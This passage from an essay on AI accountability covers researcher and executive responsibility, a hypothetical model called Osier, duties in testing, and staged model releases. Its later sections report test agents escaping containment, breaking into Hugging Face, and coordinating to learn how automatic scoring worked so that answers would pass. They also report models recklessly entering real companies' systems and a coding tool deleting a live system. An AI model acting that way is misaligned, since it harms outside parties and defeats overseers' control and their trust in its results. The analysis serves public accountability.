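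Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. But they accept that changing the combination can make accountability possible again, so their view is fairly close to Thompson's.

### Do scientists have a special excuse?

Researchers, unlike executives, can offer the excuse that their job is to find things out and other people decide what to do with the results. Physicists argued about this after the atomic bomb. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known case for the excuse in 1947. He argued that understanding nature takes everything people have, so society should not handicap scientists by making them responsible for how others use their discoveries. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, reports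 that Time magazine quoted him as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that knowledge is more valuable than anything else. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, replies that nobody would hand over their children for chemical experiments, even if there were no other way to learn what the chemicals do. A milder version is that moral responsibility would slow science down by more than it is worth. Whether it would depends on the case. Before the first atomic test, Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. He found that it could not, and the work took little effort compared with what was at stake.

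Jalloh defends a narrower reading, on which only scientific values belong inside scientific work but a scientist may voluntarily take on other responsibilities. Bridgman did so himself when he contributed experiments to the bomb project and when he wrote to Bethe in 1946 about the risk that a planned test would explode the ocean. He worried more that the public would find out that scientists had taken the chance and would turn against science.

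Even if Bridgman was right about discovery, Calder's researchers were building a product to sell. In a 2002 essay for the Nobel Prize website, the biologist Lewis Wolpert agreed with Bridgman that knowledge is morally neutral, but thought ethical questions arise when people use science to make a product. Bridgman's excuse therefore applies much better to the university mathematician who published a training method than to the team that trained Osier.

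Douglas herself thinks scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who creates one unknowingly, but should have known, is negligent. If the risk from skipping the tests was unreasonable, Calder's executives were reckless, because a researcher had told them about it. The researchers who never checked what was in the archive were negligent at most.

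A job can sometimes reduce these ordinary duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, because the legal system assigns other people to uncover them. Douglas finds no equivalent arrangement in science. Society could create one by having overseers with real authority take part in every decision scientists make, but scientists would then lose their autonomy. They must therefore either think about the consequences of their work themselves or let somebody else run it.

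This choice is the weak point in Douglas's argument when the scientist works for a company. Calder's researchers have already given up much of their autonomy to executives who wanted a product by a certain date, but nobody took over the job of thinking about harm, so the researchers have not been relieved of it. Still, Douglas's argument applies fully to the many technical choices that researchers make and their managers never see. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, Douglas (2021) later observed that recent statements of scientists' duties tie research freedom to social responsibility, whereas most twentieth-century views had set them against each other.

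J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) that "the physicists have known sin". But in the same lecture he called the responsibility a scientist can take for the fruits of their work modest and ineffective.

Joseph Rotblat, who had left the bomb project on moral grounds, was more hopeful. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) proposed a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists. He later endorsed a student pledge whose signers promise not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment, and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. Nobody at Calder intended harm, so only the second promise would have applied to Osier.

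An oath may not prevent harm, because a voluntary one mostly attracts people who were already inclined to be careful, and a project can go ahead with the others. Rotblat said that the arms race would be over if all scientists refused to work on weapons of mass destruction. For an oath, however, Rotblat (1999), in *Science and Humanity at the Turn of the Millennium*, claimed only that it would have symbolic value and might make young scientists think. Professional codes have a similar weakness. Vardi, in *Who Is Responsible Around Here?*, complains that the Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics but is reluctant to confront technology companies that blatantly violate it.

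Wolpert also objected that experts should not make ethical decisions on the public's behalf, but should publish what they know and leave the decision to elected representatives. This is a good reason for researchers not to decide alone what technology society may have, but not a reason to help build something they think is dangerous. Publishing what they know is also difficult if their employer owns the results.

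### What AI workers say about it

Interviews suggest that many people who work on AI take responsibility only for their own task. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers who worked in a chain of separate components and services. The engineers took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled, so they could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain.

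Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, report on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviewees largely agreed that AI was already affecting society but struggled to say who was responsible for the problems. Most often they blamed the data. One described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits" and said nobody understood or was accountable for the whole. Some developers did accept responsibility, saying that only they knew how the systems worked, and one said that developers can't close their eyes and blame what goes in. Interviewees consistently expected other people or institutions to make trade-offs, such as those between fairness and accuracy. A senior AI policy specialist described his role as telling others that they had a choice to make.

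The sample was broad and included a salesperson, and the interviews are now three to five years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is a larger review, covering 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Awareness of responsible AI had grown and companies had made the work more routine, but practitioners often still lacked the training, expertise and organisational support to do it well. This could lead people to avoid responsibility even if they care about it. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia, so the findings may not hold for Chinese developers.

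Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues drew on interviews with 27 professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven a mixture of social and technical. They found that some practitioners were unaware of accountability standards or had no contact with them, a problem they had missed in their literature review.

The engineers who limit their responsibility to what they control are partly right, but people can usually warn about more problems than they can fix. The Calder researcher, for example, asked for more tests.

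### Should executives be personally liable?

Executives have the control that researchers lack, and some people want the law to reflect this. In the Fortune article *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives should face personal legal consequences. Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and invests in Anthropic and xAI. He argues that a corporate penalty is often a tiny fraction of a company's value, so executives treat it as another expense. They can personally make billions from a decision and lose nothing if it endangers the public.

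Tsetis does not want to punish executives for every failure. He would hold them liable if they know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, if they underfund their safety teams or ignore the teams' warnings, or if they hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. (A later section covers the liability of companies.)

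His evidence is mostly his own experience. He says that being legally responsible for what customers swallowed kept him awake at night, made him look for risks that weren't on any checklist and helped build the trust his business needed. This is a plausible account of how liability can improve a company, but it comes from one successful founder and can't show how many careful people the same rules kept out of the industry.

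Personal liability could well drive away the people the public would most want in charge. Someone who expects an AI system to eventually cause serious harm has more reason to turn down the job than someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. If cautious candidates turn it down, the law will have made the industry's leadership more reckless.

This would be a powerful objection to making executives liable for every accident. It is much weaker against a rule that covers only known dangers, because executives can avoid liability by taking precautions that a cautious executive would take anyway. The Calder executives who refused the tests after a specific warning would be at risk, but they could have avoided it by running the tests and fixing what they found. Tsetis's rule about underfunding is harder to defend. Almost any safety budget looks too small after a disaster, so even a careful executive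 might reasonably fear being judged with hindsight.

A rule that depends on what executives know also gives them a reason not to find out. They could discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, or decide not to order a test whose result might incriminate them. Tsetis expects the opposite, that executives would make sure they heard about problems early. He is more likely to be right if the law also covers executives who deliberately avoid finding out, as Thompson's moral test does. With that addition, and without the vague rule about budgets, the case for personal liability is stronger than the case against it.

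### What a researcher can do

A researcher who thinks a project is dangerous can object internally, refuse to work on it, report it to someone outside or resign. Objecting internally requires the least sacrifice, but it works only if someone with authority listens, and at Calder nobody did.

Refusing works best for people who are hard to replace or have some say over which work their company accepts. A professional identified as Erik told Anthis and colleagues in an interview that he had blocked a government project to automate a university's scholarship decisions, though doing so was apparently against his own interests. But when someone on a team of 400 refuses a task, the company can usually give it to someone else.

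Reporting to outsiders can bring in people with the power to act, but often at great personal cost. Rotblat wanted whistleblowing to become part of the scientist's ethos and warned that the price might be very heavy. His example was Mordechai Vanunu, whom Israel imprisoned for revealing details of its nuclear programme. (Some newer laws protect AI whistleblowers, as a later section explains.)

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts on social media. He told Axios that he left over safety and competitive pressure. He also gave up a good deal of money, because his stock options would have vested two months after he left (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity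 Vested*, 2026), around the time of Anthropic's record flotation.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon had quit, but Hubinger was still working there. Resigning brought Coxon a huge audience but ended his access to the models and his say in how the company tests them. A researcher who stays keeps that access and influence. But anyone who believes their employer is gambling with lives needs a better reason for staying than that a replacement would do the same work. A real chance of changing what the company does is a good reason, though it gets weaker each time the company ignores a warning.

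How much people would have to sacrifice affects what morality can demand of them. In most workplaces, people risk little by telling a manager about a serious danger, so almost everyone who notices one has a duty to speak up. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice and usually changes less. It is admirable in many cases, but a duty only when the work itself is seriously wrong or when staying means helping to hide the danger.

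### Blame without credit

Some of the people who helped make Osier are not among the 400 names. Calder paid several thousand contractors by the task to rate Osier's answers, including its repairs to pump programs. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the reliability of supposedly autonomous AI often depends on hidden workers of this kind, such as data annotators and content moderators, and that the system gets the credit for their expertise.

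They may also be convenient people to blame. M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system close to them fails, even if they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Medsker and Virmani apply it to an incident with Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon assigned to fix a defect in one of its cloud services in December 2025. Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

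Amazon's explanation was partly true, because the permissions were a mistake. But it left out that the tool decided to delete a working system, and that Amazon had failed to make AI agents follow its rule that two people must approve such changes. Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented the outage, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to restrict what agents are allowed to do. Whoever set the permissions could have prevented it, even if nobody could have stopped Kiro once it had started.

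Amazon blamed an engineer, and none of the accidents that Medsker and Virmani describe ended with a company blaming an annotator. The claim that data workers risk being blamed is therefore more a prediction than a finding, but it is reasonable because the professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed often blamed the data. After the flood, Calder could easily say that Osier had learned from bad ratings.

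That would be unfair to the raters. According to Medsker and Virmani, companies treat such workers' objections as training signals, not as professional judgments. A rater who noticed that Osier kept raising pressure limits could give each answer a low score, but had no way to tell anyone at Calder why. The people who designed the rating system could have provided one, and they should answer for not doing so.

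## What do developers owe when they test a model?

When Calder's researcher asked for three more weeks of testing, Calder was in the best position to do the work. It could run Osier as often as it liked, with or without safeguards, and it employed the people who understood how Osier had learned. But Calder was about to earn money from Osier, and a bad result would have delayed the launch. Every developer that tests its own model has this conflict of interest.

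A developer can get the result it wants without faking anything, either by testing only for dangers it doesn't expect to find or by stopping after the first reassuring result. A developer that owes the public a test must therefore run one that the model could fail.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the executives had granted the three weeks. The researchers start by choosing a threat, which means stating who might do what harm with Osier. They choose an intruder with ordinary programming skills who uses Osier to take control of a water company's pump over the internet. But the flood came from a repair that the night engineer had asked for, so the researchers could have studied intruders for three weeks without noticing that Osier raises pressure limits. Because a test for one danger can easily miss another, a careful developer would also test the uses it sells the model for.

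Next they try to find out the most Osier can do. They put a spare pump on a closed network, give Osier the tools an intruder would have, and switch off the safeguards that block attacks. Real developers do much the same. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, called a flag. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. If the safeguards stayed on, a developer could mistake a blocked attempt for a lack of ability, and an intruder might later find a way around the block.

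Before seeing any results, Calder sets a threshold for delaying the launch, such as Osier taking over the pump in at least 5% of attempts. The right figure depends on how much damage a takeover would do and how many people might try one, so choosing it is partly a moral judgement. Setting it in advance at least stops the executives from picking a figure they already know Osier's result falls below.

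Osier then succeeds once in 20 attempts. That is exactly 5%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Even if Osier had failed all 20 times, its true rate could still be nearly 14%. The researchers would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. When a result is this close, Calder should run more attempts and treat Osier as over the threshold until they are finished. Someone should also read the records of what Osier did. If it succeeded by finding a password that a researcher had left in a file, the success is poor evidence of how it would do on other pumps.

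Finally, Calder publishes the threat, the threshold, the number of attempts and the result, leaving out details that would help an intruder. It should also specify which version of Osier it tested and which safeguards were on. In Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that developers' published evaluations may not have represented how they used their models, which often run inside the company without safeguards.

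### Who has to prove what?

After three weeks, Calder would have had more evidence, but not certainty. Some people would then require the developer to show that its model is safe before release, while others would allow the release unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

*Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some researchers fear, a mistaken release could destroy humanity's future, which is worse than losing some years of benefits to a mistaken delay. Tests may also fail to detect a danger, especially if a model hides it. And developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors. The essay compares AI developers with drug companies, which in the United States must run trials and get government approval before selling a drug.

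The point about access is the most persuasive, because it holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely. If outsiders had to prove danger, a developer would benefit from telling them as little as possible. Calder, for example, could keep Osier on the market by refusing to let outsiders test it.

The best argument on the other side is that developers can't prove a model lacks a capability. One successful attack shows that the model can attack, but even if every attempt fails, a different method might work. Ruling out very rare behaviour also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a model does something harmful in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without any cases, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the test.

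Real tests show how easy it is to miss something. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents, models set up to act on their own, had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. If AISI had checked only ten of those runs at random, it would have had about a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even past incidents can be hard to find. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had got into outside systems during tests, and missed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

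The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug trial tests one substance, at known doses, for a particular condition. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a developer that had to prove it safe for every use could never release it. The public would lose any benefits from the model, and the officials who judged the proof would have great power over which companies could compete. *Shifting the burden of proof* concedes that researchers don't yet have a concrete standard for how much evidence would be enough.

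These are good reasons not to demand proof, but they don't justify presuming that a model is safe. An auditor who finds no problems hasn't proved there are none either. It would be fairer to make the developer show that it has looked properly for each serious danger it knows of, and that the remaining risk is small enough given the harm at stake. Critics who raise a further danger would have to give a reason to take it seriously, but they wouldn't have to prove it exists. Calder's researcher met that standard by pointing out that intruders could use the faults Osier found, so the executives needed a better answer than the launch date.

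### When the test itself does the damage

Approving a drug before sale is usually early enough, because a drug mostly endangers the people who take it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this approach may not work for AI. Even before a model's release, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient, and wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before they use a model widely inside the company.

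An incident in July 2026 confirmed that the danger can begin during testing. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, which it had been testing for cyber ability, had done this. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Europe's rules may not cover such a model, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

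The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

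OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board of this kind and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, because the leaders of that response didn't understand what the earlier team had seen. The main intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

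OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the incident "should never have occurred" and that OpenAI should have responded sooner to earlier signals. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. It had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running them on these tests. The version of the monitors it used by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

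OpenAI said in July that it had intentionally left safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that stop a model from attacking its assigned target, but not to go without monitoring, which can catch a model leaving the test and doesn't have to lower its score. The missed warnings are harder to judge, because different people knew different things and perhaps no one person deserves most of the blame. But OpenAI as a company had seen its agents get out weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and by then it could reasonably have foreseen that they might harm somebody.

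For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. It eventually found four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up.

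In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a fictional target with a real company of the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

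These incidents were smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single copy of a model, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. It also discovered the incidents itself, but only after both it and Irregular had missed them for months.

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had rerun parts of the records with the evidence altered. When it made the signs of a real environment clearer, Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said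 it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The July explanation was more convenient for Anthropic because a faulty test is easier to fix than a reckless model that customers already use. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting that explanation. But its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and until September the public had only Anthropic's first interpretation. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in about 30% of Anthropic's new tests, which is real progress but still a serious problem.

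### Would somebody else test better?

Outside testers avoid some of the developer's conflict of interest, but they usually have less access.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including training records and staff | Weak, because it profits from a pass | Secrets stay inside, so others can't check the result |
| Outsider hired or invited by the developer | Whatever the agreement allows | Better, but the developer can set the questions and need not invite the tester back | The developer may be able to remove material from the report |
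| Public body | Depends on its legal powers or on developers' cooperation | No profit from a pass, though a government may want its own industry to succeed | Can see secrets and report to officials without publishing them |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted, according to a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. It excluded how well OpenAI's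 safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would be enough, probably the questions that mattered most to Hugging Face.

Even this limited review improved the public account. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. The outside reviewers found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks, and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that their answers would pass. A developer that looked only at the scores could have mistaken this cheating for skill.

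Anthropic has offered METR broader terms for its own incidents. METR may look beyond the period in which they occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR has also proposed that developers log such incidents routinely and let independent investigators examine the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. (A later section covers laws that make audits compulsory.)

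A public body can be careless too, even with no product to sell. AISI had switched off some of the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and deliberately given the agents internet access. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it had not told the agents what they must not do online. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of noticing it, but by then the activity had gone on for days. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its report, quoted in Willison (2026).

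A developer that hires an outside firm to test its model is still responsible for the test. Irregular built the tests in which Claude reached real companies, but Anthropic chose Irregular, supplied the model and could have checked the connection. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is the right attitude for a company that supplies the dangerous part of a test.

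### What testers owe to outsiders

Ward (2026) objects in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that these tests reached real companies that "never signed up" for them. Taken literally, Ward's title would rule out almost any realistic test of a capable model, because some chance of escape always remains. Without such tests, the public would face dangers that nobody had measured. But a benefit to the public doesn't entitle a developer to use a company's servers for testing. Hugging Face had not accepted the risk and had no chance to prepare for it.

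A tester can't ask everyone on the internet for permission, so it has to keep the test away from them. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argues that the basic security practices of the past three decades still determine how such incidents turn out. This fits Anthropic's case well, but OpenAI's less so. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, whereas OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown flaws. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

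If containment may fail, the developer has to ask whether the test as designed is worth the risk. The Hugging Face case involved 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. It would have learned nearly as much about the agents' abilities if it had dropped the hopeless tasks or let the agents give up.

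Testers also owe prompt warning to anyone whose systems their models access. Anthropic contacted the three organisations described in its July report three days after identifying the incidents. The two it could reach at first had noticed nothing, so they could not have protected themselves without being told. Some of the three had weak passwords, but that doesn't mean they consented to a break-in.

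OpenAI was slower to disclose a different case. Its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers, using the site to share ways of cheating on tasks. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that two independent researchers found the edits in late August, and that OpenAI officials had by then known about them for weeks without disclosing them. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. A teacher can hardly investigate a swarm of AI agents, so a developer that learns of such activity should tell the site's owner at once, even if its full report will take months.

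A bill introduced in the US Congress that July cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report serious events only when they happen outside "structured testing". This limit could exempt incidents like the break-in that prompted the bill.

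## What do developers owe when they decide how to release a model?

Once Calder knows how well Osier finds faults in pump programs, it has reason to share the model with water companies and to keep it from intruders. Its options range from using Osier only inside the company to publishing the model's parameters, and they differ most in how much of a mistake Calder could undo.

### From internal use to open weights

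Using Osier only inside the company is the easiest choice to reverse, because Calder can retrain, restrict or delete it without affecting customers. But only Calder's own staff get a better tool. Thieves and careless employees can still cause harm, as METR warned about unreleased models.

Calder could instead give Osier to selected partners, such as twenty large water companies. It could check their security first, watch for problems and end their access if necessary. The partners would gain an advantage over companies Calder didn't choose, and towns with small water companies would stay exposed.

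Calder chose to release Osier as a hosted service. Anybody who accepts the terms can use it over the internet, but the model stays on Calder's computers, so Calder can add filters, close an account or switch the model off. It can't take back what Osier has already produced. An intruder who has copied a list of faults keeps the list, and Marl kept the answers it used to train its imitation. Hosting also makes customers depend on Calder's permission and prevents researchers from examining the model's parameters.

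With open weights, anyone with suitable computers can run, study and alter Osier, and nobody can take it away from them later. This also means Calder could correct very little after release. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that users can remove a published model's safeguards or train it further to add dangerous abilities. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and malicious users have good reason not to.

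A developer can always widen access to a model later, but it can't withdraw weights it has published. So if it is unsure how dangerous a model is, it should start with a release it can reverse and use the time to find out. OpenAI tried this in 2019.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a few lines of text into several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 117 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. By May it was calling this a staged release, meant to give people time to study each version before the next came out.

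Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reconstructs the release of GPT-2 from interviews with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and abusive posts. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, used it to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and found them alarmingly good. Staff also expected later models to be more dangerous, and wanted researchers to get used to withholding some models before doing so really mattered.

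The plan could work only if others capable of building a similar model also held back. In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news. In tests, people trusted its propaganda more than propaganda by human writers. The team kept the largest version from the public, but when researchers emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers, he looked up their names on Google and then gave it to them.

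In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken about 200 hours and roughly $43,000 of computing, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI staff called him and explained how propagandists might use the model, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, told him that this model would probably do little harm, but that developers needed a habit of caution before they built dangerous ones. Leahy agreed at once and withheld his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

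Two graduate students at Brown University published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, and Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released its largest version in November, partly because similar models were already available. It reported that machine-written disinformation had not yet spread across public platforms as feared.

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. A malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download a similar model, and several companies, including Hugging Face and the Israeli developer AI21, voluntarily followed OpenAI's schedule. The delay probably prevented little harm, since the finished model did little harm once released. It was mainly useful as practice, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook later withheld models of their own because of the risks.

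OpenAI did less well at sharing the work of finding the risks. It named four outside research groups, which studied people's susceptibility to disinformation, use by terrorists and extremists, bias, and ways to detect machine-written text. Most other researchers got the larger versions only when the public did. In April 2019 one of Cameron's colleagues warned that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. Meanwhile, the Grover team and the Brown students, who could have helped, built their own models partly because OpenAI hadn't given them the access they wanted, and those models shortened OpenAI's delay.

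An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that AI researchers can help with detecting machine-written text but have no idea how someone might use it to topple a government. That is a good reason to include other experts, but not to exclude AI researchers. A developer that asks the public to wait while it studies a risk owes it to the public to involve enough people in the study.

The episode also shows why developers struggle to warn people about their own work. Shevlane observes that a powerful new ability is often enough to bring both credit and risk, so a developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is impressive. Many researchers took OpenAI's warning as a boast. Developers can best answer that suspicion by having the claim checked by people who gain nothing from it.

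### Claude Mythos

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld a model because of a much more specific danger. On 7 April 2026, it announced a programme that would give selected organisations its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

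Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, and Amazon's cloud business; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

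The plan was to let defenders repair flaws before attackers got a similar model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that an ordinary release would have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack essentially all the world's software. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, had no access to the model but called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. Others suspected marketing, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit commenters brought up GPT-2. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If Anthropic's own figure is even roughly right, the danger was real, even if the announcement also helped the company's reputation.

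On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and a weaker model answers those that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack, along with most questions about biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, remained available only to partners.

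Anthropic had good evidence for releasing Fable 5. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that removes all of a model's safeguards, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. But the two announcements are hard to reconcile, and Anthropic didn't explain in the second what had changed in the seven days between them. A developer that has just told the public that adequate safeguards don't exist owes the public that explanation.

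Fable 5 had been available for three days when, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again (DW, 2026). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

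Anthropic has since widened access in smaller steps. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that large business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, without being able to give the model other instructions. In October Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access to its advanced security tools. By November it was offering Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted security teams and life scientists, and Fable 5.2 to the public. (A later section covers the pause it announced that month.)

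Calder could copy the August step by sending a small water company a list of faults and repairs without giving anyone there direct access to Osier. The list would still help an intruder who submitted somebody else's program, so Calder would have to check who owned the program.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk if every library has a book on the subject.

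Suppose intruders try 1,000 times a year to break into water companies' pumps, and 2% of attempts succeed with tools anyone can get. Osier would attract more intruders, but it would also help water companies repair their faults. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| How Calder releases Osier | Attempts | Success rate | Break-ins | Compared with no release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | – |
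| Selected partners | 1,000 | 1.5% | 15 | −5 |
| Hosted service with safeguards | 1,200 | 1% | 12 | −8 |
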